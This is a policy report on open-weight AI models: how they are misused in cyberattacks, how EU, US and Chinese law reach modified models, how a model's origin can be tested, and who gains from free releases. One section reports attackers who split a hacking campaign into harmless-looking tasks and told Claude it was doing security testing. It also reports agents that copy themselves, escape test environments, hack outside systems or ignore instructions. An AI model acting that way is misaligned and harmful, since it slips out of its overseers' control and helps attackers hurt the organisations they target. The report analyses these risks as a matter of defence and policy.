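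The attackers could have written such commands themselves. Having a model write them may make the malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, because the commands can vary. But LAMEHUG reached the model through Hugging Face's servers, so the host could see the requests and cut off access. The attackers could have kept the requests private by hosting the open-weight model themselves.

Some of the best-documented attacks used hosted models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demand money to keep it private. In November, it attributed a campaign against about 30 organisations to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude that it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude did 80 to 90 per cent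 of the work, and a few of the break-ins succeeded.

Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent either attack, but the requests passed through its servers, so it could reconstruct what had happened, close the accounts, warn victims and use the records to recognise similar attacks. If the same group had run GLM-5.3 on its own machines, Zhipu would have seen nothing. Saxe therefore considers GLM-5.2 a more urgent problem than the stronger Mythos Preview. He thinks a criminal could manage a team of private hacking agents and check on them only occasionally.

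These cases show that attackers use AI and that open models remove a source of warnings. They aren't enough to tell whether open models have caused more attacks, because known attacks are not a representative sample. Developers report misuse of the models they host, but misuse of a privately run model may never be seen by anyone who could identify it.

### Agents that copy themselves

All these attacks had a person behind them. Some researchers also worry about an agent that keeps copying itself to new machines after its operator has lost control of it or abandoned it.

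Open weights remove one of the barriers to an agent becoming independent of the model's developer. An agent that uses a hosted model can copy its harness and instructions to another machine, but every copy still sends its requests to the developer, who can cut them all off. To avoid this, the agent would have to steal the weights from a guarded server. An agent built on Qwen can copy the weights from its own disk or download them from Hugging Face.

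Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested such copying in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024). They gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct a harness with a command line and told them to replicate. An attempt counted as a success only if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five. In a 2025 follow-up, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, including one whose model had only 14 billion parameters.

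Copying files and starting a program is ordinary work for a coding agent, though, and the researchers had supplied the machine, which a real runaway agent would have to find for itself. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, tests more of the skills a runaway agent would need. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, include obtaining money, computing power and model weights, and getting installed on new machines and staying there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent cloud machines and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

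Models have improved since then. In December 2025 the same institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent. The hacking results of 2026 matter too, because an agent that can take over a badly defended network can steal computing power instead of renting it. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), some of the agents that escaped their test environments that summer then hacked into outside systems, though escaping is only one of the steps an agent would need to take to survive outside a sandbox.

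Hardware remains an obstacle, especially for the strongest models. Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. Sending it at 100 megabits per second would take 31 hours, and the copy would need about 59 ordinary 24-gigabyte graphics cards. The compressed Qwen4-35B-A3B would arrive in 27 minutes and would need only one card. A small model can therefore be hidden on many more machines than a large one, but it is likely to be worse at breaking into them.

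Money and accounts are obstacles too. Cloud companies require payment and often proof of identity, so an abandoned agent on a rented machine stops when the bill goes unpaid. It could try to earn money by fraud, but would then need a bank or a payment service. A human accomplice could supply the accounts, but then a person would be in charge of the agent again.

Whether such agents would spread depends on how many new copies each one makes before someone shuts it down. Suppose a copy survives for 10 days on average and needs 20 days to set up another. Each copy then makes an average of 0.5 new ones, and 100 escaped agents would lead to about 200 in total, including the original 100, before the last one was shut down. If setting up a copy took 8 days, each would make 1.25, and the number of agents would grow until they ran out of suitable machines or defenders shut them down faster. Quick repairs,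 identity checks and watchful cloud companies can all keep the number of new copies per agent below one, even if a few agents escape.

An agent also needs a reason to copy itself. Pan and colleagues told their agents to do it, and a criminal could do the same. Without such an instruction, an agent might still copy itself to help complete a long task. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, so telling an agent not to copy itself might not be enough.

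### Evidence that would settle the size of the danger

A trial with people could measure how much a new open model helps an attacker who already has other tools, which capability tests don't show. Researchers would recruit teams with modest hacking skills and give each the same simulated company to attack, with staff defending it. One group of teams would have only ordinary tools and a search engine, the second a hosted model with its safeguards on, the third an older open model, and the fourth the new one. The difference in results between the last two groups would be the marginal risk of the new release for attackers at this skill level.

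Such a trial would have to be large. If 30 per cent of teams succeeded without the new model and 50 per cent with it, the researchers would need about 90 teams in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They should also vary the defenders' tools, because a trial that gave the new model only to the attackers would not measure how much it helps defenders.

Records of real attacks would show whether criminals behave as the trial suggests. Investigators would need to record which model an attacker used, whether it ran privately or on a host's servers, and which parts of the attack it carried out. Bengio and colleagues recommend that countries share reports of serious cyberattacks involving AI. If attacks rose after a major open release, mainly among companies slow to install security updates, that would be strong evidence of added danger. If the number of attackers stayed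 the same and they only switched tools, the release would have added little danger.

Researchers could test self-copying agents against recreated versions of the obstacles that earlier tests left out: identity checks, bills and defenders who delete the copies they find. They could then measure how long each copy survives and how many new copies it starts. If each copy started well under one new copy on average, even with the best open models, that would mean today's obstacles still work. If the average approached one, governments would have a reason to strengthen identity checks at cloud companies before the next model release.

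## Can law reach a chain of modified models?

The law can reach companies that have something to lose, such as a government contract or access to the European market. It has little control over the weights themselves, and regulators often can't tell which model is inside a product. The European Union exempts almost all fine-tuners from the duties it puts on model developers. The United States limits what its own agencies buy but lets private companies use Qwen. China's draft export controls don't cover technology that is already public.

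Suppose Alibaba publishes Qwen4-35B-A3B, and a two-person company in Berlin fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of customer service conversations. The company publishes the result as "Helpdesk-35B" without mentioning Qwen. A host in Dublin sells access to Helpdesk-35B, and the furniture shop, in France, builds its agent on it.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets the Berlin company rename and sell a modified model, but it already requires the company to pass on the licence and keep the original copyright notices. Alibaba could sue if the company removed the notices, but it would gain little from suing a two-person company. Lawyers also disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training program calculates them and no person writes them.

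### What Alibaba owes under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the products built with them. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to keep technical documents ready for regulators, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training data.

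Developers of open-source models can be exempt from the duties to document the model for regulators and to inform companies that build on it. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, describe the model's architecture and use, and choose a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

A model with "systemic risk" cannot have the exemption. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token:

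C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If Alibaba trained both of the following models on 30 trillion tokens, which is an assumption, the results would be:

- Qwen4-35B-A3B: 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 5.4 × 10²³
- Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B: 6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.7 × 10²⁵

The small model is far below the limit, but the flagship is above it, and would be if trained on anything over 17.5 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained the older Qwen3 on 36 trillion, so the flagship probably counts as a systemic-risk model. If it does, its developer must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

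A smaller model can also lose the exemption because of its licence. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines rule out licences that allow only research, cap the number of users, or require a separate agreement for some commercial uses. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's licence may not qualify. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee note that new Chinese licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, the kind of term the Commission rules out. Qwen4-35B-A3B has the standard Apache licence and should qualify.

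The furniture shop might prefer a model without the exemption, because Alibaba would then have to tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The Berlin company would take on a model developer's duties if it changed Qwen enough. The Commission's guidelines set the line at one third of the computing used to train the original model. For Qwen4-35B-A3B, with the assumed figures, that is 1.8 × 10²³ operations. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens takes:

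6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ = 1.8 × 10¹⁸

This is 1/100,000 of the line, which the company would reach only by training on 10 trillion tokens. If the company can't find out how much compute Alibaba used, the guidelines set a fixed line instead. For a model without systemic risk, that line is a third of 10²³ operations, still about 18,000 times more than the company used.

A company like Anysphere, which continued Kimi K2.5's original training, could come much closer to the threshold. If it crossed that threshold, it would have to document only its own changes.

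The rule spares small companies paperwork, and Qwen has so many derivatives that regulators could hardly read documents for all of them. But the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of danger, because a few harmful examples can undo its safety training. Someone who turned Qwen into a hacking tool this way would have no obligations as a model provider, while a company that spent months teaching it Icelandic might have to produce a full set of documents. The Commission calls the one-third threshold indicative, so it could add a test based on what a modification does.

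### The host, the shop and the calendar

The AI Act imposes few obligations on the Dublin host if it only runs Helpdesk-35B for others. Data protection law still applies to the host, because customers' names and addresses pass through its servers.

The shop has more duties because it put the agent together and runs it under its own name. It has to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. If it used the same model to rank job applicants, it would be running a high-risk system, which requires human oversight and records. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

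Model developers' duties began earlier. The Act lets the Commission fine them from 2 August 2026, by up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025, including Qwen2.5 and the first Qwen3 models, have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

Alibaba does business in Europe, so a fine would hurt it. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model, but Alibaba could delete only its own copies. A developer with no European business might ignore the Commission or exclude the EU in its licence. In that case, under the guidelines, whoever builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. The duty then falls on a company that regulators can find, though that company may know little about how the model was made.

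### American law in force

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and the furniture shop could run Qwen in Ohio without telling anyone. The federal rules in force apply to what the government buys. Suppose an American software company builds a help-desk agent on Helpdesk-35B and offers it to the Department of Agriculture.

The strongest tool is a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that a council reviews suppliers and recommends which to exclude. The Department of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence's office for the intelligence agencies.

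DHS used this law against DeepSeek. Its order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). Agencies must remove such products or ask for an exception. The assistant company Lindy.ai moved its work to DeepSeek-V4 to save money, according to Li's *As Washington restricts Chinese AI technology* (2026) in the state-run Beijing Review. A civilian agency probably couldn't buy Lindy's assistant now, although a private company still could.

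DHS published the order on 20 October, months after issuing it. Bot Mutiny gives the issue date as 24 July, while Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, gives 26 June. Johnson notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese model the order names, so the Agriculture Department could still buy an agent built on Qwen.

DHS's stated reasons mostly concern DeepSeek's hosted service, such as the storage of user data on servers in China. Those reasons don't apply to a contractor who runs the downloaded weights in Virginia. DHS also said the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses. This is the only one of its main reasons that still applies when others download and modify the weights.

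Agencies may struggle to find these products. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes third-party versions as a major tracking problem. It is also unclear how far "developed using" extends. In January 2025 DeepSeek published Qwen models that it had trained on R1's answers. If another company had trained a Qwen model on those answers, the model would contain none of DeepSeek's weights, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the phrase covers it.

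The second rule in force is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government. It took effect on 19 October and applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an agent or a similar product that handles government data. An agency can still buy meals from a caterer that uses Qwen to plan its deliveries.

The clause treats open-weight models more strictly than fully open ones. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, explains that a fully open model is one whose weights, code and training data anyone can inspect. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a contractor need not pass the clause's foreign-control requirements down to fully open models, but that this exception doesn't cover models that publish only their weights. The software company selling the help-desk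 agent would therefore have to ask its suppliers about Helpdesk-35B's origin. It must make its best efforts to vet subcontractors and report a serious violation within 72 hours.

Nvidia's Bruce Andrews objected to this approach while GSA was still drafting the clause. "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," Andrews wrote. His rule would be easier to enforce, because an agency can see which companies handle its data, but it would not help against a flaw that came with the weights.

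American courts have given the government wide discretion over what it buys. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court let the Defense Department remove Anthropic from its supply chain. The court broadly interpreted the same 2018 law that DHS used against DeepSeek. If the government can exclude an American developer, it can presumably exclude Alibaba.

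### American proposals

*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two of several proposals that would go further, both before Congress in October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop the government from using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department. It names Alibaba and covers "derivative models" made by fine-tuning, distillation (training on another model's outputs), compression or merging.

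The EU rule depends on how much a modifier added, while the Senate text depends on how much of the original remains. Helpdesk-35B is still almost entirely Qwen, so it escapes the EU duties but would fall under the Senate text's ban. The Senate text is harder to apply to models with a small Chinese share, such as a merger of five models of which one is Qwen, because it covers only models "substantially" derived from a banned one.

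The White House has discussed requiring private companies such as Airbnb to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US companies to disclose Chinese AI model use*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. Officials hoped to discourage the use of these models without new restrictions, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support.

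Such a rule would have to define "use". Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", while the House committees found that a Qwen-based assistant handled about 80,000 interactions a day. Both can be true, because use can be measured by models, requests or spending. A company that bought Helpdesk-35B in good faith wouldn't disclose that it was using Qwen, because it wouldn't know.

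Other bills respond to complaints that Chinese developers trained their models on the outputs of American ones. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft that would have the government identify offenders and consider sanctions, including adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List. SC Media reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has unanimously passed legislation of this kind. Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the list for copying.

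| Measure | Status in autumn 2026 | Would it affect Helpdesk-35B? |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | In force | No, it names only DeepSeek |
| GSA contract clause | In force | Yes, when an agency buys a product built on it |
| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced in the House | Yes, in federal systems, if Alibaba counts as an entity of concern |
| Section 1651 of the defence bill | Senate proposal | Yes, in the Defense Department |
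| Disclosure on company websites | Under discussion | Only if the company knows that it is Qwen |
| Sanctions for copying American models | Bill passed by a House committee | Not directly, since they would target the developer |

### What the House committees recommend

The two House committees made 12 nonbinding recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing information about threats, penalizing developers who copy American models, and agreeing on lasting rules with allies.

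The ban they want on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work would extend what DHS has already done to DeepSeek. The government could probably impose much of it under the 2018 law. Keeping Qwen out of a private electricity company's control room would be harder, because that law covers only what the government buys. Congress or an industry regulator would probably have to act.

Smalley lists several recommendations for the chain itself, including a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials" and systematic testing of Chinese models. A ban that covers derivatives depends on these measures. Without them, suppliers that disclose their use of Qwen would lose contracts to suppliers that don't.

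American businesses are resisting broad limits on open-weight models. In July, 179 technology founders and companies asked the White House to preserve access to these models, including foreign ones, and to address specific security risks instead. In December, the Business Software Alliance made a similar appeal to lawmakers (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

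### Why export controls and sanctions hardly touch published weights

Export controls work where someone can withhold the product. Officials can hold up a shipment of chips, and their June 2026 order led Anthropic to shut off two hosted models. Khawam argues that controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain.

Published weights offer few such points. American export rules generally don't apply to software and technology that is freely available. The Commerce Department wrote a rule in January 2025 for exporting the weights of the most powerful models, but it left out published weights and withdrew the whole rule that May. Export rules also control what leaves the United States, while the House committees are worried about a model coming in.

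The Entity List has the same limitation, because it restricts what American companies may supply to a listed company. Zhipu is on the list, yet Hugging Face, an American company, could still use Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Listing Alibaba would make it harder for the company to buy American technology but would not by itself prohibit anyone from downloading Qwen.

The Constitution's protection of free speech is another obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that this protection covers computer source code, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Courts have not settled whether it also covers weights. A person can't read 35 billion numbers as an argument, but researchers publish and study weights to learn how models work. Even if weights count as speech, a court could uphold limits aimed at what a model does, provided the government showed a strong enough reason.

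Sanctions based on the president's emergency powers face a further difficulty, because the 1977 law behind them exempts "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the administration's orders against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from carrying TikTok unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

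Congress could pass a similar law for Qwen, forbidding American hosts and model-sharing sites to carry it. This would remove the most convenient sources and affect thousands of honest users, but it would not reach foreign sites or copies people already have. The government would also find it harder to defend than the TikTok law. That law rested largely on the data the app collected from 170 million Americans, while a model running on a company's own computer normally sends no data to Alibaba.

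### China's draft export controls

China might restrict the next Qwen model before the United States does. On 16 October 2026, its Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

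Qwen4-35B-A3B came out seven weeks after the draft, and whether it counts as already public depends on the final rules. This hardly matters in practice, because nobody can recall the copies. The draft could matter a great deal for Qwen4-Max, because Alibaba would need a licence to publish the model's weights if its technology is on the final list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

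The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. Alibaba could therefore keep serving a French shop from Hangzhou, but might need a licence to install the same model in a data centre in Frankfurt. This would favour the arrangement that sends data to China, the opposite of what Europeans who want to keep their data in Europe need.

Access through an API may not be safe either. The House committees write that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If it did, a company that depends on Qwen4-Max could suddenly lose access, while the furniture shop would keep its copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B but might never get a successor.

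The draft places no duties on the Berlin company or the Dublin host, since neither exports anything from China. If the host offered Helpdesk-35B to the public inside China, the host would be subject to rules in force since August 2023, which hold providers of public AI services responsible for what their models produce. Services that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities. Like the AI Act, these rules put most of the burden on whoever offers the service.

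### How to tell where a model came from

All the American proposals about derivatives assume somebody can show that Helpdesk-35B comes from Qwen. Helpdesk-35B's developer has removed the Qwen name, and fine-tuning has changed the file's hash, but the weights have barely changed.

The simplest clues are the model's dimensions and its vocabulary. If Helpdesk-35B has the same number of layers as Qwen4-35B-A3B and splits words into the same tokens, it is probably a descendant. A match isn't proof, because developers can copy a published design and train a new model from scratch.

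Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence. Training starts from random numbers, so models trained separately by different companies have unrelated weights. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the correlation between two such models' weights would typically be around 1/4,096, or 0.0002. A fine-tuned copy's weights usually have a correlation close to 1 with the original's.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat this simple comparison. The units in a layer have no natural order, so a program can shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match. The model then gives exactly the same answers, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that first matches units by how they respond to text. The test still worked on models disguised this way, and it could identify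 which parts of a small Llama model Meta had taken from a larger one. A simpler version, for undisguised models, correctly identified every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models.

These tests need both sets of weights. With a hosted model, an outsider can only ask questions and compare the answers. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) tried this on more than 600 models in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. Their method found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the models it flagged were derivatives. Suppose an inspector uses it on 1,000 products, of which 100 contain Qwen. If it finds 85 per cent of those and 90 per cent of its flags are correct, the inspector would find 85, miss 15 and wrongly flag about 9 others. That is accurate enough to decide whom to investigate, but not to justify cancelling a contract. The largest models in the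 study had 4 billion parameters, so results for larger ones might differ.

Developers can also give a model hidden marks that help identify its descendants. Alibaba could train Qwen to answer a secret question with a set phrase, then ask Helpdesk-35B the same question to check whether it was built from Qwen. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Xu et al., 2024) found that such marks can survive fine-tuning. Technically, they are the same as the hidden triggers that worry Qwen's critics, and they work only if the developer wants people to find the model's descendants. Accidental marks may help too. If a product with another name tried to reach Alibaba's proxy, as Qwen3.8 models did, its buyers would have good reason to ask which model it was built from.

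Distillation is the hardest case. If the Berlin company trained a new model on Qwen's answers, that model would contain none of Qwen's weights, so comparing the two files would not reveal the connection. Similar answers would be weak evidence, since text from many AI models is widespread on the web and ends up in other models' training data. The Senate's definition still includes distillation, so it covers models whose origin may be impossible to prove without the company's own records.

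A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it can be to settle in public whether one model was derived from another. An anonymous group called HonestAGI argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Qwen2.5-14B, citing a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied the claim. Outsiders had to decide which side to believe because there was no agreed test and no neutral body to run one.

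### What an inventory of models would need

Technical tests catch some developers who hide a model's origin. When developers aren't hiding it, a record of the origin distributed with the model would be cheaper than testing. Software companies already keep a similar record, called a "bill of materials", which lists a program's components so that the companies can find every product affected by a newly discovered flaw.

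For the furniture shop's agent, the record would start with Qwen4-35B-A3B and the hash of Alibaba's file. The Berlin company would add the hash of Helpdesk-35B, the type of training data and the training date. The host would note any compression it applied, and the shop would add its own adapter and the harness. If someone discovered a flaw in Qwen, the shop could see from the record that its agent was affected.

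The shop gets a correct record only if each of the three companies before it passes the record on correctly. If each does so nine times out of ten, the shop's record is correct 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). In this example, the first error is the Berlin company's omission of Qwen, which everyone after it copies in good faith. A digital signature could prove that the Berlin company wrote the entry, but not that the entry was true.

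Large organisations struggle to list even the models they use directly. DoorDash's count for the House committees left out Chinese models on which it had spent little. ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

An inventory also has to keep up with changes. A router may send one request to Qwen and the next to a different model, and a host may replace a model without telling anyone. The GSA clause requires contractors to report within seven days any change that makes a model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. A new base model might have none of these effects, so a buyer who cares about origin would have to ask for notice of every replacement.

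### Can regulators enforce such duties?

A blind trial could show whether the technical tests are good enough. A government institute would prepare 200 models, half of them descended from Qwen, and disguise some by shuffling, merging or heavy retraining. Several laboratories would then try to identify the descendants, first with the weights and then only by questioning the models. They should report results for distilled models separately. If the laboratories found 95 of the 100 descendants from the weights without misidentifying any of the others, a regulator could reasonably require suppliers to hand over weights for inspection. If they did much worse, a ban on derivatives would mostly catch companies that had admitted using Qwen.

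Inspectors could check inventories in a similar way, by choosing 200 products at random from those that agencies have bought, obtaining the weights and comparing them with the suppliers' declarations. If they found no undeclared Chinese model, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of all such products contained one that their tests could detect. Finding 20 products with undeclared Chinese models would mean that about a tenth of the declarations were wrong.

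The existing rules will soon provide evidence too. In Europe, the evidence will be whether Alibaba publishes a proper training summary for Qwen3.8, and what the Commission does if it doesn't. In the United States, it will be whether agencies find DeepSeek in any product whose seller had not mentioned it.

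## Who gains when capable models are free?

Companies that build on open-weight models gain most clearly. Developers compete to offer them good models cheaply, and nobody can take back a model they have downloaded. Alibaba gains if enough of these companies later pay for its cloud services or its closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee fear that China will also gain lasting power over users of Chinese models. DoorDash's experience suggests that companies can still switch models easily for most uses. But if the best free models are all Chinese, they may only be able to switch from one Chinese developer to another.

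### Why Alibaba gives models away

An extra copy of a model costs Alibaba almost nothing, so releasing one is profitable if it brings in more sales than it displaces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people download a small Qwen model and one in a thousand later spends $5,000 a year on Alibaba's cloud, bringing in $5 million a year. If 200 of the downloaders would otherwise have paid $5,000 a year for a hosted version, Alibaba loses $1 million in sales but is still $4 million ahead. With a flagship model, 2,000 might have paid, and Alibaba would lose $10 million to gain $5 million. This would explain why Alibaba gives away small models more readily than large ones.

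Free models also build loyalty. The furniture shop has fitted its harness to Qwen's tool calls and tested its instructions on Qwen, so if it needs a stronger model, another Qwen will probably take the least work to adopt. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* similarly describes Alibaba's approach as a family of models that developers reuse as components.

Outsiders also improve the product. Unsloth compresses Qwen models to run on home computers, which saves Alibaba the work. Zhang reports that 16 chipmakers and developer communities announced support for MiniMax's video model H3 on the day the company opened it in August 2026.

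A free model puts pressure on rivals' prices. This hurts companies that sell only access to their models, but cloud companies can gain because cheap models lead people to buy more computing power. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua told Zhang that restrictions on advanced chips had also pushed Chinese companies towards efficient models that customers can run themselves. A developer with too few chips to serve everyone loses less by letting people run its models on their own chips.

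The Chinese state has its own reasons to support free models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written of using cheap exports to create "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State funds and subsidised computing help developers bear heavy losses. The quoted statements are good evidence that some officials want foreign companies to depend on Chinese models, but they don't show that the plan is working.

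### What the adoption figures count

Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on the leading site over a year, according to the House committees' report, as cited by Bot Mutiny. The figure comes from a review Hugging Face (2026) published in March. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* puts the American share at 36.5 per cent and dates the period from February 2025 to February 2026.

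China also leads in other counts. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a study of popular new models in which China had 44 per cent of downloads and the United States 28 per cent. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

But download counts don't measure how much a model is used, because a download is only a copy of a file. If the shop's server downloaded Qwen twice a day, it would add 730 downloads a year, while Airbnb could download Qwen once and use it for 29 million customer interactions in the same year. Totals also favour tiny models, which few people would use to run an agent. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with under 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and that no model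 released in 2026 had reached the top 25 by August.

*Relative Adoption Metric (RAM)* (Lambert, 2026) corrects for size by dividing a model's downloads by the median for the ten most popular models in its size class. A large model with 3 million downloads scores 2 if the median for its class is 1.5 million. This makes large and small models easier to compare, but the score is still based on downloads.

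Alibaba's own figures need particular care. Fortune (2026) reports that Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) gives the same total but no time span, and counts downloads from both Hugging Face and Alibaba's own site, ModelScope. The Google and Meta figures cover only Hugging Face, so the comparison probably exaggerates Qwen's lead.

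Alibaba also claims more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of 151,448, 2.6 times Meta's total, with Google second at 82,506. Earlier counts were just over 100,000 at the end of 2025, and people added about 40,000 more in the first seven months of 2026, or roughly 180 to 210 a day, so the figure of 151,448 is well supported for Hugging Face. Many of these derivatives are only compressed copies or small adapters, and the count excludes the private models of companies such as Airbnb.

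OpenRouter's figures come closer to measuring use, because they count the tokens models process for its customers. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) report that Chinese models processed more tokens than American ones for 19 weeks in a row up to 6 September. The ranking can change quickly, though. Tencent's Hy4-preview took first place with 14.7 trillion tokens, nearly five times its total the week before. In August, when eight of the top ten models were Chinese, Alibaba was not among the developers Zhang named. Qwen may be the favourite for making derivatives while other Chinese models handle more of OpenRouter's traffic.

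OpenRouter's ranking doesn't count customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Visits to chatbot websites show the opposite pattern, with American models receiving 93 per cent of them in August 2025.

These figures count self-hosted use only as downloads. Airbnb and DoorDash paid Chinese developers nothing, so there were no sales to count, and IANS notes that spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use the technology. DoorDash had to work out which models mattered from its own computing costs. A reliable estimate for the whole economy would require asking many companies to do the same.

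### Two loops

Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* how wide adoption could help China in the long run. Luong is an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

In the first, digital loop, Chinese companies release weights, developers around the world adopt and modify them, and the companies build on the results. The better models then attract more developers. In the second loop, businesses use cheap open models in factories, warehouses and robots. This use produces data that improve the models, and better models suit more businesses. Small models connect the two loops because a factory can fine-tune them and run them on modest hardware.

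The first two steps of the digital loop hold up well, since people do download Chinese models and publish many derivatives. It is less clear that the benefits return to the company that released the weights. In one of Luong's examples, ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built a video captioning model from a Qwen model, and it became the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025. ByteDance clearly gained from Alibaba's work, but the example doesn't show what Alibaba gained in return. Airbnb keeps its fine-tuned weights and customer records. Alibaba can learn from methods that other developers publish, but so can American companies.

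Popularity can bring in money. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. But Luong acknowledges that the success of Chinese open models has not clearly led to a larger share of the market for applications such as chatbots, where companies can earn more.

The evidence for the physical loop is thinner. One factory in Guangdong used camera data to improve its quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20 per cent and saved about $140,000 a year. Those data would improve a general model only if the factory shared them with a developer. A co-founder of Z.AI wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", and Chinese law limits the sharing of personal data. The government is trying to overcome these obstacles with a national data registry and by letting companies list data as assets in their accounts.

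Luong argues that American export controls miss this second loop because small models need few advanced chips. Fine-tuning does need few, but the factories still start from models trained on many chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad.

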